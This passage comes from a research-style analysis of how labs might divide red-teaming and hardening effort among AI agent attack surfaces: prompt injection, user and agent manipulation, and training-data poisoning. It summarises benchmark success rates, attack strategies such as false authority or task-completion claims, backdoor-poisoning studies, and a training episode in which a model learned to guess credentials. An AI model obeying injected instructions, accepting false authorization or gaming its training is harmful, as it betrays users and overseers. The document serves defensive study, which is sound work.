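The tests of Fable 5.1 show the same thing. Besides Shade, Gray Swan ran a benchmark that it built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers, using attacks from its public competitions. The benchmark's 1,804 attacks are fixed in advance and had worked well across different models. They cover 37 scenarios in which the attacker tries to steal private data, destroy files, take over a system or move money. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in computer use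 4.1% of the time, in coding 0.3% of the time and in other tool use never.

On this benchmark, computer use is the most vulnerable surface and coding is nearly safe. Under Shade, however, attack attempts on coding succeed over 100 times as often as attempts on computer use.

The contrast is clearest for the older model that stands in for Fable 5.1. On the fixed benchmark, 1 of 1,653 attacks succeeded when the stand-in answered, compared with 4 of 5,471 when Fable 5.1 did. The stand-in seemed no weaker, so a lab with only these results would have had no reason to examine it. Under Shade, however, the stand-in accounted for every recorded breach in coding.

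Improving the attacker can matter as much as changing the model. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Claude Opus 5 in coding, with the model's reasoning on and no probes, the stronger version raised the share of successful attempts from 2.68% to 90.93%. In the running example, undoing an increase that large would take five units of effort.

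The stronger attacker also changed the models' ranking. Opus 5 looked over three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the first version of Shade, but clearly less robust against the second. The number of scenarios breached barely reflected this change for Opus 5, rising only from 27 to all 40.

Real attackers could succeed more or less often than any of these rates suggests. Anthropic describes the stronger Shade as a stress test, because it was trained and scored on the same 40 scenarios. That probably makes the figures too high for an attacker who has never seen the target. But Shade was not retrained against the newest models, and an attacker who trained against them might do better.

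A benchmark can change from one report to the next. The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Fable 5.1 system card puts the figure at 4.8%. Between the two reports, the version of the benchmark that Anthropic reports gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the tests began to include requests passed to older models. A lab that compared this year's coding figure with last year's computer-use figure could mistake a change in the test for a difference between the surfaces.

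Comparisons between developers have further problems. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to injection, but tested rival models through public services that may have had some. Anthropic also left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because attackers had tailored their attacks to those models. Claude's lead is still probably real, because the gaps are large. The strongest rival model on the benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most others failed between 24% and 53% of the time.

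### Deceptive users and other agents

There is no comparable set of figures for manipulation. OpenAI's nearest figure covers users who try to override higher-priority instructions. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of these attacks. Hidden instructions succeeded about 75 times as often. If injection and manipulation breaches did equal damage and each unit of effort halved the risk, equalizing the remaining risk would take about six more units of effort on injection than on manipulation.

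It would be unwise to rely on the low rate, because the attacks came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. The rate therefore partly reflects how well the model learned to resist that attacker, and a patient fraudster may try attacks that GPT-Red didn't.

Anthropic instead measures whether a model will help a user who openly asks for harm. It tested the model behind Fable 5.1 on 61 malicious coding requests, such as writing malware, and repeated each one ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the time. It also refused 85.7% of 112 harmful computer tasks, such as collecting data on people without permission. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

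The 9.7% failure rate here and the 0.05% at OpenAI measure responses to different kinds of misuse, so they do not show that one company's model is 200 times as easy to manipulate. Someone can ask outright for malware without deceiving the agent, or try to override its instructions without wanting malware. The hackers who took over Instagram accounts did neither. They made requests that the accounts' owners could reasonably have made. Testing for that weakness requires pairs of similar requests, one from a user entitled to make it and one from a user who is lying.

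Anthropic's behavioral audit comes closer to this. It found that the model accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. For an agent that handles other people's accounts, this may be the system card's most important finding on manipulation, but it only compares two models and doesn't measure how often false claims would succeed.

Long conversations may also be riskier than single messages. In Anthropic's tests on elections, the model gave a harmless answer to 99.67% of single harmful requests, but responded appropriately in 90% of longer adversarial conversations. The two tests are scored differently, so the user's persistence may not explain the whole gap. In one conversation, the user kept rephrasing a request for a list of invented political supporters. The model continued to refuse, but its refusals described how someone could make such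 a list.

Manipulation by other agents is even less well measured. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit has relatively thin coverage of settings with several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests with several agents used planted instructions, so they measured injection rather than whether an agent believes another agent's lies. An attacker who controls one company's agent may soon have many opportunities to try to deceive other agents.

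### Poisoned data

Studies of poisoning usually report how much bad data an attack needs. The figure of about 250 poisoned examples that Kim and colleagues cite comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). In that paper, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

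A larger training set would protect a model if attackers had to corrupt a fixed share of the data, but not if they need only a fixed number of documents. The leveling formula takes a probability as its input, so to use the 250-document figure, a developer would have to estimate the chance that an attacker can complete every step of the attack.

The attacker first has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic's system card describes some of the obstacles. The company's crawler collects public web pages, skips those behind a password and follows site owners' instructions about what it may read. Anthropic then removes duplicates and filters what remains, so 250 copies of one page might not all stay in the data. The attacker also has to publish the pages before the developer gathers the data for that model.

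The hidden behavior then has to survive later training, someone has to give the finished agent the trigger, and the result has to be more useful to the attacker than gibberish. If the attacker had a 50% chance at each of the five steps (collection, filtering, later training, triggering and a useful effect), the whole attack would succeed about 3% of the time. At 80% each, it would succeed about 33% of the time. Souly and colleagues measured how much data the model needs to learn the behavior, which leaves most of these chances unknown.

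Attackers who supply feedback or training tasks directly could skip some of the hurdles. Some of the exercises Anthropic used to teach the model to operate computers unintentionally rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials, and related cheating then appeared in exercises the model had not trained on. Anthropic checked every such exercise and removed the faulty ones from future training. Nobody planted the faulty exercises, so the episode doesn't show how often attackers succeed, but it suggests that testing an agent only on the tasks someone tampered with would understate the damage.

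Poisoned memories and documents are easier to test, because the tester can plant one and see what the agent does. The results depend heavily on what the test counts. An agent might save a false memory in half of all trials but act on it in only a tenth of those, so the success rate is 50% if the test counts saved memories but 5% if it counts actions. The lower rate is the relevant one for expected loss.

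### Different units and missing losses

A lab would have to put these figures on one scale before using them to divide its effort. An injection success rate may be measured per attempt, per scenario, or per attack the agent encountered. Anthropic used the last of these for browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with Anthropic's best safeguards. An agent that rarely opened the poisoned page would have a lower rate per attempt without being any better at resisting what it read.

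Figures are also sometimes attributed to the wrong surface. VentureBeat lists 4.7% as Opus 4.5's failure rate in coding, in a comparison of Anthropic's 200-attempt tests with OpenAI's mostly single-attempt ones. The Decoder reports the same figure as the result of Gray Swan's general injection benchmark. A team that relied on VentureBeat's description would plan as if a general figure measured the weakness of the coding surface.

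The choice of test can affect the division of effort more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose a breach does equal damage through coding and computer use, each unit of effort halves the risk, and the budget is large enough to cover both. If a lab treated the fixed benchmark's figures for Fable 5.1 as breach probabilities, leveling would give computer use almost four more units than coding. With the figures from the first version of Shade, it would give coding seven more units than computer use.

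Breaches rarely do equal damage, and developers hardly ever estimate how much they do. Anthropic checked by hand that every successful browser attack on its models occurred in a low-severity scenario, and Gray Swan limits its benchmark to actions that would be hard to reverse. Such categories help, but they don't show how many minor leaks are as bad as one stolen payment. With probes on, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeed about 29 times as often through coding as through computer use. If a breach through computer use did 29 times as much damage, the expected loss per attempt would be about the same for both surfaces.

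A deployer can often supply this number better than the developer can, because the deployer knows what the agent can reach. The same model might be able to delete customer records at one company but only draft replies at another. The developer could publish attack success rates by surface and leave each deployer to multiply them by its own losses. Leveling also depends on what each breach is worth to the attacker, which no developer's tests measure.

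### What a twofold error does

Leveling requires only the ratios between breach probabilities, not their true values. If the defender in the running example underestimated the expected loss on all three surfaces by half, it would still choose two units for injection and one each for manipulation and poisoning. Similarly, a harsh test doesn't change the allocation if it overstates every breach probability by the same factor, but an error on only one surface can.

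The table below shows what happens when the true losses are 8, 4 and 4, the attacker knows them, and the defender gets one wrong by a factor of two.

| Defender's mistake | Injection, manipulation, poisoning (units) | Attacker's best return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Takes injection to be 16 | 2.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 2.52 |
| Takes injection to be 4 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 3.17 |
| Takes manipulation to be 8 | 1.67, 1.67, 0.67 | 2.52 |
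| Takes manipulation to be 2 | 2.33, 0.33, 1.33 | 3.17 |

A twofold error moves two-thirds of a unit, or a sixth of the budget, to or from the misjudged surface. Overestimating a surface raises the attacker's best return by 26%, because the extra effort is taken from all the other surfaces and leaves each only slightly weaker. Underestimating it raises the return by 59%, because all the missing effort comes from that one surface, which an attacker who knows the truth will attack.

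With $n$ surfaces that all receive effort, an error by a factor of $f$ on one of them multiplies the attacker's best return by

$$f^{1/n}\ \text{(overestimate)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad f^{\,1-1/n}\ \text{(underestimate)}.$$

The gap between the two grows with the number of surfaces. With eight surfaces, a twofold overestimate costs 9% and a twofold underestimate 83%.

Twofold errors are small by the standards of the figures above. The rate for Opus 5 in coding rose 34-fold when Gray Swan improved its attacker. If the defender underestimated injection by a factor of eight, it would spend nothing there, and the attacker's return would be 8, the same as with no defense.

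A defender who is unsure about one surface should therefore lean toward the higher estimate. Suppose the loss from manipulation is equally likely to be 2 or 8, while the other two losses are known to be 8 and 4. If the defender plans for a manipulation loss of 4, the geometric mean of 2 and 8, the attacker's best return averages 3. Planning for 8 lowers that average to 2.52. In this example, planning for the higher loss is best whenever there is at least a one-in-three chance that the loss is 8.

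The defender can't err toward higher estimates on every surface at once, because doubling them all leaves the division of effort unchanged. The extra effort has to go to the surfaces with the least certain estimates, currently manipulation and poisoning. It might do more good to use some of that effort first to measure every surface with the same attacker and the same number of attempts.

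## What an extra unit of red teaming or hardening buys

In the running example, each unit of effort halves the breach probability on its surface. Research on prompt injection suggests that the actual reduction depends heavily on how a team uses the unit. A team may achieve a lot in a month that uncovers a new kind of attack, but almost nothing in a month spent collecting new wordings of a known one.

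### More successful attacks, no more robustness

The most direct evidence comes from PIPETTE (He et al., November 2026), which compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each is a language model that learns to write injections by trial and error, earning a reward whenever one works. Both attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

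The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies on 40 new tasks with three methods not used in training either copy. One method used fixed text, and the other two revised their text over roughly 250 attempts. For each copy, they reported the highest of the three attack success rates.

They repeated this with a second model, Llama-8B, and with two ways of retraining. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to copy the actions it took when there was no injection.

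| Model and retraining method | Worst attack success rate, RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The attacker with more successes produced the weaker defense in three of the four settings. The exception was Qwen3-4B with fine-tuning.

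Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the gaps in the last three rows are only one or two tasks. The first gap is larger, at 19 tasks against 11, but two equally vulnerable models would differ by that much about 8% of the time. The Llama-8B rows also provide little evidence about the value of a bigger collection, because PISmith found only 7% more attacks on that model than RL-Hammer did. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that more attacks make a model weaker. But on Qwen3-4B, a collection two-thirds larger brought no reliable improvement, so the number of successful attacks a team finds may be a poor measure of its progress.

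### Measuring and rewarding new strategies

He and colleagues partly blame repetition for the lack of improvement. For example, an attacker can use an injection to claim that the user's task is already complete and then give a new one. The attacker can reuse this trick on hundreds of tasks, changing the names and account numbers each time.

PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but they measure it by the text of an attack and not by the strategy behind it. RL-Hammer, for example, could earn its variety reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

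To measure variety in strategy, He and colleagues had a language model explain how each successful injection redirected the agent, without details of the task. They converted the explanations into lists of numbers and used a statistical method to find 32 basic strategies that could be combined to approximate all of them. Another model then scored how fully these strategies explained each new injection, from near 0 for something new to near 1 for familiar strategies.

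They then scored how well each collection explained a separate set of attacks. If an attacker kept discovering useful strategies, this score should have risen as its collection grew. RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after about the first fifth of training.

PIPETTE's own attacker earns a bonus reward when an injection succeeds using a strategy not yet on its list. The system updates the list every 25 training steps, so a new strategy soon stops earning the bonus. This attacker's scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. Retraining on its attacks gave the lowest worst-case attack success rate in all four settings, between 2.5% and 20%.

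The complete system also changes how the model learns to defend itself. Against three models using it, adaptive attackers succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks. Under the stronger of the two adaptive attacks, the success rate fell from 17.5% to 2.5% on Llama-8B, from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. These drops are roughly three to four halvings in the terms of the running example. The results give only one point on each model's curve, so they don't show what half as much training would have achieved.

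These models are small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the attacker that tested them had only 4 billion. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend, since simple attacks had already broken all of them on an undefended Qwen3-4B. PIPETTE's attacker collected more attacks, and more varied ones, than its rivals did, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. He et al. add that nobody has checked the novelty-scoring model against human judgment.

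### How strategies change the return on effort

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests asking a vendor who boasts of thousands of successful attacks how many were the same one. The useful count for dividing effort is the number of attack strategies that stopped working after a month of hardening.

Counting this way also changes how returns vary with effort. Suppose ten strategies work against an agent, and each unit of effort blocks one. An attacker picks strategies at random without repeating any.

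| Strategies closed | Attacker tries one | Attacker tries three | Attacker tries all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 92% | 100% |
| 8 | 20% | 53% | 100% |
| 9 | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each unit of effort is equally useful against an attacker who tries only one strategy, but later units are much more useful than earlier ones against an attacker who tries three. If the attacker tries all ten, nothing helps until the last strategy is closed, which favors finishing one surface before starting another. Some strategies are more popular than others, so closing the most common ones first may bring quick gains against casual attackers but very little against persistent ones.

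To count attack strategies, a lab also needs an agreed list of them. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a list of 34 techniques in six classes, including false claims of authority, fictional scenarios and text in another language. Its attacker, also called AutoPI, tries every variety of every technique and then reworks the attempts that failed. With the same amount of compute, AutoPI broke 42.9% of tasks on a mid-sized open model, while another attacker, CtH, broke 84.1%. But AutoPI's successes covered 31 of the 34 techniques and CtH's only 21, even though CtH had extra attempts in the coverage test. More than 99% of CtH's successes included a claim of authority.

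AutoPI has an advantage because it searches through the same list that the researchers used to score it. When they compared equal numbers of successes from each attacker, AutoPI's lead over the best rival shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. Damianakis and Psounis also didn't retrain a model on AutoPI's attacks, so PIPETTE remains the better evidence that variety improves a defense.

Success rates can also be a misleading measure of defenses. Damianakis and Psounis describe another group's test of three defenses. The defense that lowered the attack success rate most removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while another removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

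### Attacker effort and defensive training

Extra attempts usually bring an attacker less and less. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a 2024 study of attackers who keep resubmitting altered versions of a harmful request, fitted the share of requests that succeed within $N$ attempts, $A_N$, to the curve

$$-\ln A_N = aN^{-b}.$$

With $a=3$ and $b=0.3$, for instance, attackers succeed on 5% of requests with one attempt, 22% with ten, 47% with 100 and 69% with 1,000. The curve flattens because some requests are far harder than others, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains.

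The 2024 study used its curve to forecast success rates from a tenth as many attempts, which could save a red team a lot of testing. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success rates don't follow the curve cleanly, which makes long extrapolations risky. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that large numbers of attempts also magnify grading errors. If a grader has an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting a success on each attempt, a red team that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of reporting a weakness that doesn't exist.

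Against a robust model, extra attempts may find very little. The first fixed attack that Damianakis and Psounis tried on Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded on four of 97 tasks, and up to 529 attempts per task raised this only to six. But the attacker may simply be too weak to find more. OpenAI ran GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft scenarios. They did about equally well on the easier ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A team using GPT-5.5 could have wrongly concluded that the surface was nearly secure.

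Hardening can make the next round of red teaming less productive. He et al. ran only one round, partly because the retrained model might have given a new attacker too few successes to learn from. OpenAI avoids this by training attackers and defenders together, so that the attacker improves as its targets do. The defenders' resistance to attacks held out of training rose fairly steadily throughout, and faster than when the attacker stayed the same. OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for some of its largest runs of this type of training. Attackers later succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in a simulated red-teaming exercise.

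This suggests that hardening against injection can still help at a very large scale. It doesn't show how much each extra unit helps, because OpenAI changed other things between models and didn't publish how much computing power went into each improvement.

The best estimates of that return come from much simpler models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that when a defender uses twice as much computing power to train a model against attacks, an attacker needs less than twice as much to keep a 2% success rate. The attacker therefore has the advantage when model size is fixed, but larger models shifted the balance toward the defender.

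*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalyzed public data on models that classify text. The training needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as the 0.6 power of model size, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. If that held for agents, hardening would take a smaller share of the training budget as models grew. Canale also proves that estimates from small models can be too low for large ones when the work combines several tasks that grow at different rates.

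Diminishing returns are a reasonable working assumption for injection as long as a team keeps finding new strategies. More copies of old attacks seem to give flat returns. If attackers can try every strategy, the last few may matter far more than a smooth curve implies.

### Returns on manipulation and poisoning

There is no comparable curve for manipulation. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks than on other attacks.

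Studies of conversational attacks mostly measure the attacker's effort. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested attacks that use a simulated conversation to lead a model toward a harmful answer. Within ten attempts, the attacks succeeded on every goal against one small model and on 96% of goals against a larger one, and doubling the number of attempts added little. More robust models took more attempts to break, so limiting attempts protected them considerably but did little for weak models. For a deployer whose customers have verified accounts, limiting repeated requests might take little effort, but it would help only if the model could withstand the first few attempts.

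Canale measured how much training it takes to stop a model from agreeing with users who are wrong, a problem related to manipulation. The amount grew as roughly the 0.9 power of model size, but the uncertainty was too large to say whether it grows more slowly than model size. It also isn't clear that a model that corrects a user's mistakes would be better at noticing a lie about who owns an account.

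The return on defending against poisoning can depend almost entirely on whether the defender knows the backdoor's trigger. Canale planted a backdoor in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed it when the defender knew the trigger, but general safety training without that knowledge failed at four of the five model sizes. More safety training may achieve nothing until someone finds the trigger, after which a small amount is enough. That favors putting effort first into tracing where data came from and searching for triggers. This was a pilot study of one kind of backdoor. It did not test corrupted memories, documents or tools, and no one seems to have measured how the returns on defending against those change with effort.

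### When hardening one surface affects another

The running example assumes that work on one surface doesn't affect the others. Training can break this assumption because the same model handles every surface, so training on one can make the others more or less secure.

OpenAI excluded coding agents from GPT-5.6's injection training, along with some kinds of attack and some datasets from other areas. The model still resisted more than half of the attacks in each excluded category, and 89% in the best one. Resistance learned from one set of attacks can therefore carry over to another, at least between types of injection.

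Hardening a model against one attack may protect it only against similar attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, larger models trained on an attack in one position in the text also resisted it in a nearby position, but no model reliably resisted it at the beginning of the text.

Training a model against one kind of attack can also make it more vulnerable to another. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic found that teaching early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 to recognize injections in tool results made the models more likely to follow instructions in text that users pasted in. They also cite an experiment in which adding attacks clustered around two templates to the training data raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

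We don't know whether training against injection helps or harms resistance to manipulation. PIPETTE teaches a model to check that each action serves the user's request, which offers no protection when the user is lying. It might even make the model more obedient to a dishonest user, but He and colleagues didn't test this. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on both attacks from users and hidden instructions, and its resistance to both improved, so the results don't show whether training on one kind of attack helped with the other.

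A small spillover can change the best division of effort. Suppose each unit spent on injection also has $s$ times the effect of a unit spent on manipulation:

$$L_2 = 4\times 2^{-(x_2+s x_1)}.$$

| Effect of injection work on manipulation | Best division (injection, manipulation, poisoning) | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Helps ($s=0.25$) | 2.18, 0.64, 1.18 | 1.76 |
| None ($s=0$) | 2, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Harms ($s=-0.25$) | 1.85, 1.31, 0.85 | 2.23 |

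A defender who kept to (2, 1, 1) without noticing the harm would face a loss of 2.83 through manipulation. To catch the harm, a lab would have to retest every surface after each round of training, including those it didn't work on.

### Usefulness lost on ordinary tasks

He and colleagues also counted how many of 97 ordinary tasks each model completed when there was no attack.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-8B |
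|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 40.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer's attacks | 54.6% | 29.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, PISmith's attacks | 60.8% | 25.8% |
| Fine-tuning, RL-Hammer's attacks | 49.5% | 15.5% |
| Fine-tuning, PISmith's attacks | 53.6% | 16.5% |
| PIPETTE | 64.9% | 41.2% |

With these two collections of attacks, fine-tuning protected the models better than reinforcement learning did but usually made them less useful. After fine-tuning, Llama-8B completed fewer than half as many tasks as before, so some of its apparent robustness may come from doing less overall.

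Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. For Qwen3-4B, choosing fine-tuning over reinforcement learning lowered the worst attack success rate under PISmith by 35 points and the completion rate by 7.2 points. If one task in a thousand carried an attack, that choice would be worthwhile only if the harm from one breach exceeded the value of about 200 completed tasks. The true threshold is probably higher, because the researchers tested security on tasks that were easy to hijack.

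PIPETTE did not make either model less useful, and its apparent gains amount to only three tasks on one model and one on the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score to the whole task, so an agent that ignores the injection but gives up scores no better than one that obeys the attacker. PIPETTE also scores each word the agent writes, by comparing how likely the word would be under an instruction to ignore the injection and under an instruction to obey it. The agent can then learn which of its words came from following the attacker, without learning to give up. On Qwen3-4B, adding this score raised the completion rate from 60.8% to 64.9%.

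Defenses outside the model can be even more disruptive. Under one attack on Qwen3-4B, a filter called PromptGuard let only 0.24% of injections succeed, but the agent finished 16% of its users' tasks. PromptGuard discards a whole document when it detects an injection, including whatever the user needed from it. With PIPETTE, 1.43% of injections succeeded and the agent finished 58% of the tasks. Damianakis and Psounis tested three other defenses that restrict what the agent can do, and these lowered completion rates by 18 to 32 points when there was no attack.

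These losses matter for dividing effort because users experience them all in the same agent. If separate teams harden the agent against injection, manipulation and poisoning, each might accept a small loss of usefulness that looks reasonable on its own, while the combined loss makes the agent hardly worth using. A lab could prevent this by setting one limit for the total loss and making the teams share it.

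### Moving effort as results arrive

A red team doesn't know the return on each surface in advance, but it can start testing and shift its effort as it learns. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. The team has to divide its effort between the surface that has given the best return so far and others that may turn out to be better.

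*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) applies one solution, Thompson sampling, to a library of 30 jailbreaks. The same method could choose which surface to attack next. Each surface starts with two numbers based on its past attack success rate, $p$:

$$\alpha=5p+1, \qquad \beta=5(1-p)+1.$$

Each surface's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ define a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is. The program draws one rate at random from each surface's distribution and tests the surface with the highest draw. It adds 1 to that surface's $\alpha$ if the attack succeeds or to its $\beta$ if the attack fails, then draws again.

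Suppose attacks have succeeded 60% of the time through injection and 20% through manipulation. Injection starts with $\alpha=4$ and $\beta=3$, manipulation starts with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=5$, and injection has the higher draw 88% of the time. If only one of the next ten injection attacks succeeds, injection's values become $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=12$. Manipulation then has the higher draw 46% of the time, so the two surfaces get nearly equal testing, and no one has to decide when to move on from injection.

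The jailbreak study found that past success rates were a good starting point, but when a new defense changed which attacks worked, they became less reliable and live results were most valuable. A red team should therefore expect its old success rates to be misleading after each round of hardening.

Bandit methods need many attempts. In *RedTWIZ* (2025), attackers in a competition spent 200 interactions trying every strategy equally before an algorithm chose how to spend the next 200. *Red-Bandit* (2025) found that its method outperformed a rival when it had enough queries to explore. Automated attacks can easily supply that many attempts, but a lab that assigns four months of expert time one month at a time gets only four results and can't learn much from them.

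The bigger danger is that a bandit algorithm rewarded for each successful attack will keep returning to a trick that works, much as PISmith did. It would be better to reward it for finding strategies that nobody had found before, weighted by the damage each could do.

Another way to avoid repetition is to block each weakness as soon as the red team finds it. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists an agent's tools and sources, then writes realistic requests that lead the agent to read from each one. When the system finds a planted instruction, it temporarily blocks the instruction, the source or the tool, so that further tests reach places the search hasn't covered. The blocks are not meant as permanent repairs.

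A team also has to decide when to stop testing a surface. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule of thumb, approximates the chance that the next successful attack will use a new strategy. It divides the number of strategies seen exactly once by the total number of successful attacks. If 500 successes include five strategies that appeared only once, the chance is about 1%, and the team might move to another surface.

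This estimate covers only what the same attacker would find by continuing in the same way. When Damianakis and Psounis had AutoPI keep reworking one strong attack, it reached 20 techniques within 100 attempts per task and no more in the next 500. When AutoPI instead swept through the whole list, it reached 24 after 100 attempts and 31 after 529. A team that sees no new strategies should try a different kind of attacker before moving its effort elsewhere.

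## Whether attackers see defenses and switch surfaces

Attackers, like red teams, can shift their effort as they learn which attacks work. Leveling defenses across surfaces is worthwhile only if enough attackers move to the weakest surface, and hiding a weakness helps only if they can't find it by trial and error. Researchers have hardly studied whether either condition holds for AI agents, but there are decades of records on what hijackers, burglars and card thieves did when a favorite target became harder to attack.

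### Hijackers, burglars and card thieves

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years, according to University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analyzed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, using a statistical model in which each kind of attack can respond both to a new policy and to the other kinds. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges but, in the long run, also increased assassinations.

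According to the University of Alabama article, attackers replaced hijackings with other complex attacks one for one. A count of attacks can understate the harm of such a shift. NSF, the US science funding agency, reports that Sandler concluded attackers who bypassed protected buildings and targeted people may have caused fewer incidents but greater harm to people.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarizes a 2006 review that pooled five studies of airport security. Tighter security led to about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant, which is consistent with attackers switching entirely to other kinds of attack but doesn't prove that they did. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so their results are not all independent.

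Ordinary crime shifts less when defenses are added. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects such as better street lighting and locks. In 26% of their observations, crime moved to places or categories that the project didn't cover, and in 27% it fell there too. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall comparison, less crime was usually displaced than prevented. One explanation for the wider benefits is that offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends.

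Chips make payment cards hard to counterfeit but don't protect online purchases. In October 2015, US card networks began to hold shops without chip readers liable for counterfeit fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) found that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. These figures are consistent with fraudsters switching to remote fraud, but this is only a before-and-after comparison, and online shopping was growing anyway. Remote fraud also rose by more than in-person fraud fell, so displacement can't explain the whole increase.

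Partial displacement can still cancel the benefit of hardening. Suppose hardening a surface prevents some breaches, a share $\delta$ of them happen through another surface instead, and each of those does $r$ times as much damage. The total loss falls only if

$$\delta r < 1.$$

If attackers replaced a quarter of the prevented injection breaches with poisoning breaches, hardening against injection would still reduce total damage unless a poisoning breach did more than four times as much damage as an injection breach.

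People who attack software may switch faster than hijackers did. A kidnapping requires weapons, accomplices and somewhere to hold the victim, but an attacker can copy an injection from a web page into a bug report in a minute. Automation reduces the effort further. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes an attacker model that writes reusable text to wrap around any malicious goal, so attackers can change goals without creating a new attack.

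Attackers may also switch more slowly, because they often can't tell that anything has changed. Hijackers could see a metal detector, but someone who hides an instruction in a web page isn't notified when an agent ignores it. Leaving the text there also takes no effort, so they have little reason to move on after an attack fails. Some switches, such as from hiding text to holding a believable conversation with a bank's assistant, also require new skills.

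### Injections on the open web

Most prompt injections on public web pages are old, simple and copied. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from an October 2025 archive, for 3,963 telltale phrases. They confirmed about 15,400 injections on 11,700 pages. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common one told the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

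Few of these texts came from criminals. About 78% were in content from the site's own operator, and many tried to stop AI systems from copying the page or to expose bots that filled in forms. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or an agent's instructions. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarize a sample of the pages, the models followed the injection in about 1.6% of 5,200 trials.

Khodayari and Acharya also checked older copies of the pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then. This suggests that many injection authors don't revise their text as models improve, but the study included only pages that still had injections in October 2025, which excluded any injections that had disappeared by then. By January 2026, about a third of the injections embedded in visible page elements or their hidden equivalents were gone. Most probably disappeared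 for ordinary reasons, such as a job listing expiring.

The search method is also biased toward copied attacks, because it looks for known phrases and misses anyone who writes something new. The true share of original attacks could therefore be much higher than the measured share.

Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It searched a large archive of the public web for known patterns, had its Gemini model classify the results and then checked them by hand. Most were pranks, attempts to improve search rankings or efforts to keep AI agents away. Google found few attempts at data theft and little use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. Attackers therefore seem to adopt published techniques slowly, at least on the pages Google could search, which excluded most social media.

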